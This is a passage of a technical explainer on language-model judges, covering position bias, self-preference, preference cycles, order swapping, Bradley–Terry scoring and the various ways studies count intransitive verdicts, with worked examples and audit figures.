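# Intransitive verdicts, position bias and self-preference in language-model judges

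## How language models judge pairs, and what consistent judging would be

A judge model is a language model that picks the better of two answers to a prompt. Developers use judge models because human raters are slow and expensive, and because many prompts (a travel post, advice on a difficult letter) have no single correct answer that a program could check. They use the verdicts to rank models on public leaderboards and to train new ones. Researchers have found three faults in judge models. Position bias means that a judge can favour an answer because it comes first, or because it comes second, whatever the answers contain. Intransitivity means that a judge's verdicts on several pairs can contradict one another, so that no ranking fits them all. Self-preference means that a judge can favour text written by itself or by a model of its own family.

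### One judgment, step by step

AlpacaEval, a widely used test of how well models follow instructions, relies on a judge model. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) reprint the judge's prompt in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. The system message describes the judge as an efficient assistant that selects the best model by the quality of its responses. The user message contains the instruction both answers respond to, followed by the first answer, labelled "m", and the second, labelled "M". It ends with a request to reply with only the label of the better answer.

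The reply is therefore a single token, the unit of text (a word or part of one) that a language model produces at each step. Before it produces a token, the model computes a probability for every token it could produce, and these numbers hold more information than the reply alone. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, turn them into a win probability for the first answer:

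p = P(first label) / (P(first label) + P(second label))

Suppose the model gives "m" a probability of 0.60 and "M" a probability of 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over tokens that are not valid replies. The first answer's win probability is then 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

When a model provider does not release token probabilities, Liusie and colleagues suggest running the same prompt many times and counting how often each answer wins. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the verdict has to be located within a longer text. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reads the probabilities at the position that the reply format prescribes for the verdict. If there is none, it uses the last position where the possible verdicts together hold more than half of the probability, and if that also fails, it records a tie. One can also ask the judge to state the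 probability that one answer is better. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tried this with GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025. The stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.27 for the token probabilities. A win probability of 0.75 computed from the tokens therefore does not mean that the answer is better three times in four.

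The usual safeguard against position bias is order swapping, in which the judge sees the same pair twice, once in each order, and a rule combines the two results. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, used a strict rule, under which an answer wins only if the judge picks it in both orders and any other result is a tie. They also mention showing each pair in a random order, which requires only one judgment per pair. The bias then evens out over many pairs but can still affect any single verdict. Xu and colleagues instead average the win probabilities from the two orders and call a tie if the average lies between 0.475 and 0.525. The two rules can disagree. If answer A has a win probability of 0.75 when shown first and 0.35 when shown second, the average is 0.55 and A wins, whereas the strict rule gives a tie.

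Averaging helps because a lean towards one position works for A in one order and against A in the other. *BayesJudge* (2026) models this by keeping the sign of the preference between the two answers when they swap places and reversing the sign of the position bias. The bias does not cancel perfectly when the averaged scores are probabilities. For example, a judge with a slight preference for A (a win probability of 0.55 if order had no influence) and a very strong lean towards first place might score A at 0.96 in first place and 0.06 in second. The average, about 0.51, still favours A but falls inside the tie band, so a strong enough position bias hides a real preference.

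### Why pairs, and where the verdicts go

Instead of comparing answers, a judge can score each one out of ten or a hundred. Liusie and colleagues noted that people often find it easier to choose between two options than to score each one alone, and the small open models of 2023 that they tested ranked texts far better by comparing than by scoring. Zheng and colleagues wrote that scores for single answers may miss subtle differences and are likely to shift more than relative verdicts when the judge model changes.

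Direct comparison still has an advantage over marks with newer judges, for a slightly different reason. In Landesberg's tests, GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values on a scale of 0 to 100, so similar answers often got the same mark. On 7,000 matched pairs, marks produced a tie in 59.8% of cases and direct comparison in 3.9%. Recovery, the share of perfect selection's gain over random choice that the judge's selection achieves, rose from 21.1% with marks to 61.2% with comparisons. These figures slightly overstate how well both methods work, because 500 of the pairs set an ordinary answer against a deliberately bad one. In a stricter test with four candidates per prompt, the gains did not appear everywhere. Comparisons also do not help much on some tasks. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), which tested judges on software engineering, found their comparisons neither accurate nor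 consistent. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) points out that a single score remains the natural format when the mark itself matters, as in grading a student's proof against a rubric.

Comparing pairs also takes more judgments than scoring each answer separately. Twenty models make 190 pairs, or 380 judgments per prompt if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The number of judgments needed explains much of how people use the verdicts.

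A fixed-baseline leaderboard avoids comparing every pair of models. It compares each model with the same baseline model and scores it by its win rate, averaged over the prompts. AlpacaEval works this way, with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as the baseline. Adding a model requires only one set of comparisons, but the leaderboard never compares two entrants directly.

In a round-robin, every model is compared with every other. In an arena-style ranking, each model is compared with many others, but not necessarily all. The name comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The same statistical methods apply when a judge model votes instead of a person.

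The third use is in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a separate reward model that gives each answer a single number, so that winners tend to get higher numbers than losers. The language model then learns to write answers that get high numbers. When the reward is based on AI feedback, a judge model compares the answers instead of people.

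All of these uses turn verdicts on pairs into one number per item. Whether they can do so without losing information depends on how consistent the verdicts are.

### The conditions of consistency

The simplest condition concerns one pair. If the judge picks A over B when A comes first, it must also pick A when B comes first. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) calls this commutativity. If the judge gives win probabilities, A's probability when A comes first and B's probability when B comes first must add up to one. If these are 0.7 and 0.6, they add up to 1.3, and the surplus of 0.3 comes from the position.

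The remaining conditions concern three or more items, and they take for granted that each pair already has one verdict, usually after order swapping.

A judge's strict preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Suppose a judge comparing three summaries of a news article prefers the first to the second and the second to the third. If it then prefers the third to the first, its verdicts form a preference cycle, in which each summary loses to another. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, call such a cycle of three, or circular triad, the smallest unit of intransitivity. Without ties, the three comparisons can have eight combinations of verdicts. Six match the six possible rankings, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction.

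Indifference is transitive if A tying with B and B tying with C implies that A ties with C. The standard counterexample in economics is a person who cannot tell 7 grams of sugar from 8, or 8 from 9, but prefers 9 grams to 7. A judge commits the same kind of indifference violation if it ties a draft with a lightly edited version, ties that version with a further edit, and then prefers the last version to the first. No ranking can reproduce these verdicts, even with ties allowed, but the fault is milder than a cycle because a judge whose preferences fit a single scale of quality can produce it. For example, if A beats B with probability 0.52, B beats C with 0.52 and A beats C with 0.54, the probabilities fit such a scale, but the tie band of Xu and colleagues converts them to two ties and a win for A over C.

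With ties allowed, three items have 27 possible sets of verdicts, of which 13 fit a ranking and 14 do not. The 14 are the two cycles, six indifference violations (two pairs tie but the third does not), and six mixed cases, such as A beating B, B beating C, and A only tying with C. Xu and colleagues also list 14 intransitive patterns, but two of these (A loses to B, B beats C, and A beats or ties with C) fit a ranking and look like misprints.

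A judge's verdicts vary between runs and prompts, so transitivity can also be defined in terms of p(A,B), the rate at which A beats B. The definitions come from mathematical psychology, where researchers had the same problem with human subjects, who did not always make the same choice twice.

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if p(A,B) ≥ ½ and p(B,C) ≥ ½, then p(A,C) ≥ ½.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: under the same conditions, p(A,C) is at least as large as the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C).

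If A beats B and B beats C, each two times in three, the weak condition requires A to beat C at least half the time, and the strong condition requires at least two times in three. If A beats C 55% of the time, the judgments meet the weak condition but not the strong one. A cycle in which each item beats the next 60% of the time meets neither.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes the weak condition as the transitivity of preference, where "A is preferred to B" means that A wins at least half the time. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) states the condition with "more than half" throughout, so its version doesn't apply to ties. With "at least half", the condition also covers indifference, because if two of the three pairs are even, the third must be even too.

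Under the strong condition, as *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) defines it, if A ranks above B in the true order, then A beats any third item C at least as often as B does. A fixed-baseline leaderboard needs this condition, with C as the baseline. The weak condition is not enough. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 55% of the time. The weak condition holds, since A beats both rivals and there is no cycle, but a leaderboard with C as its baseline puts B (90%) far above A (55%).

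### From verdicts to scores

The usual way to turn verdicts into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item i one score s(i), and sets the chance of winning by the difference between two scores:

p(A,B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that gives ½ when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish a hard fit, which uses only wins and losses, from a soft fit, which uses the judge's win probabilities. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so one item's score can be fixed at zero.

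The Borda score is simpler and assumes no formula. It is an item's average win rate against all the other items.

Suppose a judge compares models A, B and C on 30 prompts. A beats B on 20, B beats C on 20, and A beats C on 24.

| Model | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Bradley–Terry score | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.73 |
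| B | 0.33 | – | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.33 | – | 0 | 0.27 |

In this example, both scores rank the models A, B, C, and so does a fixed-baseline ranking with any of the three as the baseline. The Bradley–Terry scores also reproduce all the win rates exactly, which requires more than strong stochastic transitivity. Odds multiply under the Bradley–Terry model. A's odds against B are 2 to 1 and B's against C are 2 to 1, so A's odds against C must be 4 to 1, a win rate of 0.80. Strong stochastic transitivity would allow any rate from 0.67 upwards. Arena-style leaderboards often print the same scores on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. On that scale, A's lead over C would be about 241 points.

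Bradley–Terry belongs to a larger family of models, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes as all those in which the chance of winning is an increasing function of the difference in scores. Every model in this family satisfies the strong condition. A judge's verdicts can therefore depart from the Bradley–Terry curve and still come from one score per item.

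Economists call such a score a utility. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) states the classical result that if a chooser has a verdict on every pair from a finite set (a preference or a tie), and the verdicts are transitive, then some utility function gives the higher number to the preferred item in every pair. No such function exists if the verdicts contain a cycle, because A's number would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's, which is impossible. Ordinary transitivity determines only the order of the numbers. The sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful only under a further assumption, such as the Bradley–Terry curve. Chawla and colleagues note that reward modelling in RLHF is based on Bradley–Terry models.

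Judge models break these conditions to varying degrees, but a fitting program still returns a score for every item, even when the verdicts form a cycle. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) warns that results from models that give each item a single score can then be hard to interpret, and proposes testing the verdicts for transitivity.

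## Position bias: verdicts that depend on presentation order

### The first experiments

Researchers found position bias soon after they began using language models as judges. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT compare its own answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. They could make Vicuna win on 66 of the questions by choosing which answer came first.

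In the same year, Zheng and colleagues measured position bias on pairs of deliberately similar answers. They produced each pair by running OpenAI's GPT-3.5 twice on a question from MT-Bench, their set of 80 questions on writing, mathematics, coding and other subjects. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46%, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, on 24%. All three tended to favour the first answer, and Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first in both orders on 75% of pairs.

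*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied position bias in 15 judges, using more than 150,000 judgments. The bias varied across judges and tasks. It depended strongly on the difference in quality between the two answers, but hardly at all on the difference in length.

### An audit of 21 newer judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, repeated the test on a much newer set of models. In March and April 2026 they ran 21 judges from nine providers, from small open models to leading commercial ones, on 2,391 pairs of MT-Bench answers. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, was zero. They then computed each judge's lean towards one position:

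lean = | share of verdicts for the first answer − 0.5 |

Every answer appears once in first place and once in second, so differences in quality cancel out. A judge with a lean of 0 picks the two positions equally often. If there are no ties, a lean of 0.192 means one position wins about 69% of the verdicts. The formula drops the sign, so these figures don't show which position a judge favours.

The leans ranged from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Thirteen of the 21 judges had leans of 0.05 or less. Newer models did not always have smaller leans than older ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had a lean of 0.083, while GPT-4o, from May 2024, had 0.045.

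Before running the newest judges, Norman and colleagues predicted that three models built to reason before answering would all have leans below 0.05. Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 did not. DeepSeek V3.2's lean was 0.094. These results are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the researchers switched reasoning off for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 to keep the judges comparable, and limited Gemini 3.1 Pro to 128 reasoning tokens.

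Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lean of 0.002 with 128 tokens for reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lean of 0.125 with none. The two models differ in other ways too, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from reasoning.

For 17 of the judges, Norman and colleagues also measured the flip rate, counting any change of verdict after the swap, including a change from a win to a tie. The average was 9.9% on MT-Bench. They put the flip rates in the earlier studies by Wang and Shi at 25% to 50%. Judges have probably improved, but by how much is uncertain, because the early studies used different pairs of answers and verdicts flip more often when the two answers are close in quality.

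Flip rates were higher on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in mathematics, coding and other fields, labelled by which answer is objectively correct. The average was 17.3%, and the rate rose for 13 of the 17 judges. For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, it rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. It fell from 3.8% to 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 3.5% to 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These two also agreed most often with the correct labels, on about 96% of pairs, compared with 68% for GPT-4o-mini. A likely explanation is that how close a pair seems depends partly on the judge, because right and wrong solutions look more alike to a judge that can't check them.

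### Lean, flips and noise

A judge's lean is its net preference for one position across many pairs, while its flip rate is the share of pairs on which its verdict changes when the answers are swapped. A judge can favour the first position on some pairs and the second on others. These preferences can cancel out in the lean, but each still produces a flip.

*BayesJudge* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on 142 of 1,000 pairs of news summaries when their order was swapped. It picked whichever summary came first on 38 pairs and whichever came second on 68. On the other 36, the change involved a tie. The difference of 30 pairs gives a lean of only about 0.015 towards the second position, although more than 14% of the verdicts changed.

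Flips can also come from noise, meaning that a judge gives different verdicts on the same pair in the same order. Suppose a judge ignores order but departs from its usual verdict 10% of the time. Two runs then disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, so an order-swapping test would find an 18% flip rate even though the judge has no position bias.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how often repeated verdicts differ. For each of 29 questions, two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared the same pair of answers 50 times. At temperature 1, the default setting, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority verdict for that question. The average was 2.9% on 14 of the questions and 23.6% on the other 15. The pairs were close by design, with both answers scoring above 9 out of 10 on average.

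At temperature 0, with ten repeats per question, the minority share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the provider's computing systems, where small numerical differences can change a reply. But the main experiment randomised the order of the answers from one repeat to the next. If the repeats at temperature 0 did the same, position bias could explain some of that variation.

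The study also reports a first-position bias in GPT-4o-mini, which gave response A the majority on 21 of the 29 questions (72%). This is weak evidence of position bias because GPT-4o-mini had written response A in every pair, so self-preference could produce the same result, as Yagubyan acknowledges. The order was also random, so a majority for A over 50 repeats may reflect a preference for that answer rather than for its position.

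The audit lets readers compare lean, flips and noise in the same judges. The last column of the table shows how often a single run matched the judge's majority verdict over three to five runs.

| Judge, on MT-Bench | Lean | Flip rate | Runs matching the judge's majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 97.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 95.7% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 94.3% |
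| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 99.5% |

Minimax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B have almost the same flip rate, but apparently for different reasons. Minimax was run three times on each pair, and its verdicts matched the majority 94.3% of the time, which implies that any two runs disagree on about 11% of pairs. Noise could therefore account for more than half of its flips. Any two Qwen runs disagree on only about 1% of pairs, so nearly all of its flips must come from the order of the answers.

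Norman and colleagues call this second pattern the consistency–bias paradox. They had predicted that at least one judge would combine a lean above 0.10 with a test–retest reliability above 0.95. Test–retest reliability is the agreement between repeated runs, corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1. Qwen 3 8B, with a reliability of 0.992, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 0.988, both met the prediction. High reliability and position bias are compatible, since a judge that always picked the first answer would repeat itself perfectly. A developer who tests a judge only by running it again can therefore miss a severe position bias.

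The audit's figures for lean and flips are not fully consistent. If a tie counts as half a win for each answer, the lean cannot exceed half the flip rate, because each pair receives two verdicts and a flip gives one position at most one extra. For Qwen 3 8B this limit is about 0.095, and the reported lean is twice that. Gemini 2.5 Flash also exceeds its limit. One possible reason is that the audit counted a tie as a loss for the first answer, which would make a judge that often declares ties appear to lean when it does not. The exact leans are therefore somewhat uncertain, but Qwen's combination of frequent flips and stable repeated verdicts does not depend on them.

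### The order effect as a number

The Bradley–Terry model can include position bias as one extra term. Davidson and Beaver proposed this for human comparisons in 1977, and Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, apply it to judge models, with a separate term for each judge. The term, b, is added to the score gap when answer A comes first and subtracted when A comes second:

- A first: p(A,B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B) + b)))
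- A second: p(A,B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B) − b)))

A positive b favours the first answer and a negative b the second. The exponent, without its leading minus sign, is A's log-odds, the natural logarithm of A's odds of winning. With no position bias, the log-odds equal the score gap.

Suppose A is slightly better than B, with a score gap of 0.5, and the judge has a b of 1.

| Presentation | Log-odds for A | A's share of verdicts |
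|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 0.5 | 62% |
| A first | 1.5 | 82% |
| A second | −0.5 | 38% |
| Average of the two shares | 0.40 | 60% |

If the judge always reads A second, the worse answer wins 62% of the verdicts. More judgments in the same order only make the wrong result look more certain. Averaging over both orders restores the right winner but shrinks the apparent score gap from 0.5 to about 0.40.

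Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities avoids the shrinkage. The mean of 1.5 and −0.5 is 0.5, the true gap, and half the difference between them is 1, which is b. *BayesJudge* derives the same result, using a different scale for the bias. Averaging log-odds requires accurate win probabilities, or enough verdicts to estimate them, since a single verdict in each order provides no log-odds to average.

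Cai and colleagues also point out that averaged win rates generally no longer fit any single set of Bradley–Terry scores. If three answers are spaced one point apart and the judge has a b of 1, each neighbouring pair appears to be 0.80 apart after averaging. The best and worst answers should then be 1.60 apart, but comparing them directly gives 1.67. This small mismatch grows with the bias. With a b of 3, the neighbouring gaps shrink to 0.20 each, for a total of 0.40, but the direct comparison gives 0.54.

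The ranking of the answers stays the same in both cases, because the averaged win rate still rises with the true score gap. For the same reason, a constant position bias b cannot create a preference cycle when the win rates weight both presentation orders equally. It can create one when each pair is shown in only one order.

Estimating b does not require showing every pair in both orders. Cai and colleagues work out exactly which sets of comparisons are enough. Comparing three answers with one another is always enough, even if each pair appears in only one order. Suppose A is shown before B, B before C, and C before A. The three score gaps add up to zero around the loop, so the three log-odds add up to 3b. A fixed-baseline test that always shows the baseline first has no such loop, so there is no way to tell from the verdicts whether a baseline that wins often is a strong model or just benefits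 from its position.

The model also explains why close pairs flip most. A judge with no noise always picks the answer with the higher win probability. If the absolute score gap is larger than the bias b, the better answer wins in both orders. If the gap is smaller, whichever answer is in the favoured position wins, so the verdict flips when the order is swapped. This judge's flip rate is the share of pairs whose gap is smaller than its bias, so it depends on the pairs in the test as well as on the judge. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that the quality gap matters, and may explain part of the increase in flips on JudgeBench.

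### The same judge on different tasks

A single b per judge is accurate only if the judge's bias is the same on every dataset, and the evidence is against this. In the audit, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had a mild lean of 0.041 on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* tested the same model on 1,000 pairs from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of news articles. Swapping the order of the summaries changed Haiku's verdict on 908 pairs. It picked the summary shown second in both orders on 794 pairs, and the summary shown first in both orders on one.

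*BayesJudge* reports that Haiku chose the second position in 87% of the 908 changed pairs. That is 79% of all 1,000 pairs, which is still extreme. It corresponds to a lean of about 0.40 on the audit's scale, roughly ten times the MT-Bench figure.

The three judges in this experiment differed widely in position bias. The values of b below are twice the coefficients in *BayesJudge* because its formula applies the bias once to each answer.

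| Judge, on SummEval | Pairs with a changed verdict | First summary both times | Second summary both times | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | −1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | −4.7 |

If ties are ignored, Haiku's b of −4.7 means it would choose the second of two equally good summaries more than 99% of the time. The summary shown first would need a score lead of 4.7 to have an even chance, and that lead would win 99% of comparisons with an unbiased judge. GPT-4o-mini, with a b of −1.1, would choose the second of two equal summaries about three times in four. Its calculated lean on SummEval is about 0.12, compared with 0.047 in the audit.

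The type of task may not fully explain the difference. The judges in *BayesJudge* had to reply with a single letter (A, B or C for a tie), whereas the audit recorded some free-form reasoning with each verdict, and writing out reasons may weaken the bias. The summaries may also have been closer in quality than the MT-Bench answers, which would raise the number of flips without any change in b. No experiment has yet varied the task and the reply format separately for Haiku. Until one does, a judge's low lean on one benchmark is weak evidence that its lean will be low on another task or with another prompt.

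The direction of the bias varies, as does its size. The judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 all favoured the first answer, while all three judges on SummEval favoured the second. A correction that assumes a preference for the first answer would worsen the bias of a judge like Haiku.

### Causes inside the model

Nearly all current language models use a network design called the transformer, and two of its parts treat earlier and later text differently. One is causal attention, which lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. The model therefore processes only the second answer with access to the other one, so it treats the two differently even if their texts are identical.

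The other part is position encoding, which gives the model information about the relative positions of tokens. In rotary encoding, a common form, attention between two tokens tends to weaken as the distance between them grows. This would tend to favour the second answer, because it is closer to the end of the prompt, where the judge writes its verdict.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, trace position bias to causal attention, which they say generally favours distant text, and rotary encoding, which they say favours nearby text. They tested this explanation by changing both parts in existing models, without retraining. Each answer could attend to the other, and the answers' positions depended on how strongly the model attended to them instead of on their order in the prompt. The modified model carries out the same computation whichever answer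 comes first, so its verdict can't depend on the order.

The experiment shows how information about order reaches the verdict. It does not explain why one judge favours the first answer and another the second, when both may use the same kind of attention and position encoding. Training is the obvious possible explanation. Two models with the same architecture could develop opposite biases if their training examples more often reward different positions, or if one learns to rely on recent text. None of the experiments described here tests this directly.

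Related evidence comes from judges that score a single answer. Their prompts often list the possible scores with a description of each, and the judge has to choose one. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) changed the order of these options for six open models, using ten orderings of a five-point scale in which each score appeared equally often in each place. A judge with no position bias would choose the score in each place 20% of the time.

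On SummEval, Google's Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, choosing the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. All the models saw the same prompts, so the direction of the bias must come from the model rather than the layout of the list. When the scores were used to select among several answers to a prompt, reordering the options changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the test.

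## How preference cycles are counted, and how many are found

Published rates of intransitivity in judge models run from under 1% to 68%, mostly because studies count it differently. Some count triads (groups of three answers to the same prompt), while others count the prompts, documents or single answers affected by at least one contradiction. Studies also differ in how they treat ties, which are common because a verdict that changes when the answers are swapped is usually recorded as a tie.

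### Strict cycles

The oldest measure applies when every pair has a winner. A triad then either fits a ranking or forms a cycle, and the measure is the share of triads that are cycles. Pokharel and colleagues call it the inconsistency rate:

r = T / C(n,3)

Here T is the number of cycles and C(n,3) is the number of triads that n answers contain, which is 56 for eight answers.

T can be calculated from the number of answers each answer beats, without checking every triad. In a triad that fits a ranking, exactly one answer beats both of the others, and in a cycle none does. An answer that beats w others is therefore the top answer in w(w − 1)/2 triads. Adding this up over all the answers gives the number of triads that fit a ranking, and the rest are cycles. Suppose one of four answers beats the other three, and those three beat each other in a circle. The first answer is on top in three triads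 and the others in none, so one of the four triads is a cycle.

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a coefficient of consistency, which puts the number of cycles on a scale from 0 to 1:

ζ = 1 − T / T(max)

T(max) is the largest number of cycles that n answers can contain. It equals n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. For eight answers the maximum is 20, so a coefficient of 0 means that 36% of the triads are cycles.

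A judge that flips a fair coin for every pair makes a quarter of triads cyclic on average, because two of the eight equally likely outcomes for each triad are cycles. The baseline for a rate of 4% is therefore 25%, not 100%. The coefficient's baseline changes with the number of answers. For a coin-flipping judge it averages 0.75 with three answers, 0.30 with eight and 0.09 with thirty, so coefficients from sets of different sizes are not comparable.

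The rate r can also depend on the size of the set. Pokharel and colleagues prove that if answers follow a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced scores, r falls in proportion to 1/n², since most triads in a large set contain answers that are far apart in score. But when they had three small open models compare households in need of housing and patients in an emergency department, r stayed about constant as the sets grew to several hundred cases. If that holds more widely, a small sample is enough to estimate r for a large set. Even if some pairs are missing, the share of cycles among the triads with all three verdicts is an unbiased estimate of r, provided the compared pairs are a random sample.

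### Violations that involve ties

Order swapping produces ties, so studies that use it need a measure that includes them. For three models, Xu and colleagues report the percentage of non-transitive cases, meaning prompts on which the verdicts on the models' three answers fit no ranking. They count a pair as tied if its averaged win probability falls inside a narrow band. Cycles, indifference violations and mixed cases each count as one non-transitive case.

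The percentage does not reflect how badly the verdicts clash. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.60. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A should then beat C with probability 0.69. If the judge gives A only 0.45 against C, the triad is a cycle, and if the judge gives A 0.05, it is still one cycle. Xu and colleagues therefore add a second measure, soft non-transitivity deviation, which predicts each pair's win probability from the other two pairs:

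predicted p(A,B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A,C) − s(B,C))))

Here s(A,C) is A's log-odds against C. (The paper prints the exponent with the opposite sign, apparently a misprint.) The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and observed probabilities, averaged over the three pairs. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. With base-2 logarithms the maximum is 1, and the two cycles above score about 0.04 and 0.33.

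This measure needs no tie band, but it penalises any departure from the Bradley–Terry curve. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.60, the verdicts fit a ranking, but the deviation is still above zero.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) count the same 14 patterns that no ranking can reproduce, but report a non-transitivity ratio, the share of sets of four or five answers that contain at least one violation. Their judges see each pair in both orders, and the pair is a tie if the two verdicts differ. A set of four contains four triads and a set of five contains ten, so the ratio can't be lower than the share of triads in violation and is usually higher. They did not report results for sets of three because these had too few violations to tell the judges apart.

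### Distance from a ranking, and answers inside cycles

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test of judges that needs no human labels. The first of its two scores, pair instability, is the flip rate, counting changes to or from a tie as flips.

The second score is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. SAGE counts the two presentation orders separately, so six answers make 15 pairs and 30 verdicts. Each pair whose verdict flips between the two orders requires at least one change, whatever the other verdicts are, so the second score is always at least 15 times the first.

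In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) represent the verdicts on one prompt as a graph in which each answer is a point and each win is an arrow between two points. If the verdict flips when the two answers swap order, the pair gets arrows in both directions. They then look for cyclic components, which are groups of answers where one can follow the arrows from any member to any other. They leave out groups of two and groups in which every pair is tied, because a ranking can reproduce those. They measure the share of all answers that belong to the remaining groups.

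### The same verdicts under each measure

These measures can disagree about the same three answers. In one example, A beats B and B beats C in both orders, but the verdict on A and C depends on which comes first, so they are tied after order swapping. This is not a strict cycle, because a cycle needs a winner in every pair. Wang and colleagues would still count a violation, because no ranking can reproduce the verdicts. Xu and colleagues would too, if A's two win probabilities against C average to about one half. In the graph, arrows lead from A to B to C, and the two-way arrow between A and C leads back to A, so all three answers belong to a cyclic component.

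The gap widens with more answers. Suppose a judge's verdicts on fourteen answers form a perfect ranking, except that the verdict on the best and the worst answer depends on which is shown first. The table gives the scores for both examples, and for a judge that decides every verdict by a coin flip.

| Measure | Three answers, one flip | Fourteen answers, one flip | Fourteen answers, coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
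| Strict cycles, each pair shown in one order only | 0 or 1 of 1 | 0 or 12 of 364 | 25% |
| Strict cycles after order swapping | 0 of 1 | 0 of 364 | 3% |
| Triads that fit no ranking, ties included | 1 of 1 | 12 of 364 (3.3%) | 59% |
| Sets with a violation (sets of four in the larger examples) | 1 of 1 | 66 of 1,001 (6.6%) | 94% |
| Pair instability | 1 of 3 | 1 of 91 (1.1%) | 50% |
| Fewest changes to reach a ranking | 1 of 6 | 1 of 182 | more than 45 of 182 |
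| Answers in cyclic components | 3 of 3 | 14 of 14 (100%) | nearly 100% |

One unstable pair among 91 gives a result of 0%, 3.3%, 6.6% or 100%, depending on the measure. Counting ties also raises the chance level. If the judge picks at random for each order of the two answers, half the pairs end as ties, and these ties contradict the remaining wins so often that 59% of triads fit no ranking.

The first row matters for studies that don't swap the order of the answers. If the judge sees the best and worst answers only once, the result is either a perfect ranking or twelve cycles, depending on which answer comes first.

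After order swapping, most of these measures miss the most extreme position bias. A judge that always picks the first answer ties every pair, which is perfectly consistent with a ranking in which all answers are equal. The judge therefore has no cycles, no violations and no answers in cyclic components, even though its pair instability is 100%. This is why a low rate of intransitivity means little unless the flip rate is also known. Yu and colleagues also report a structural entropy, which is 0 for a strict ranking and 1 when every pair is tied, so it would detect this judge as well.

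### Strict cycles in judgments of summaries

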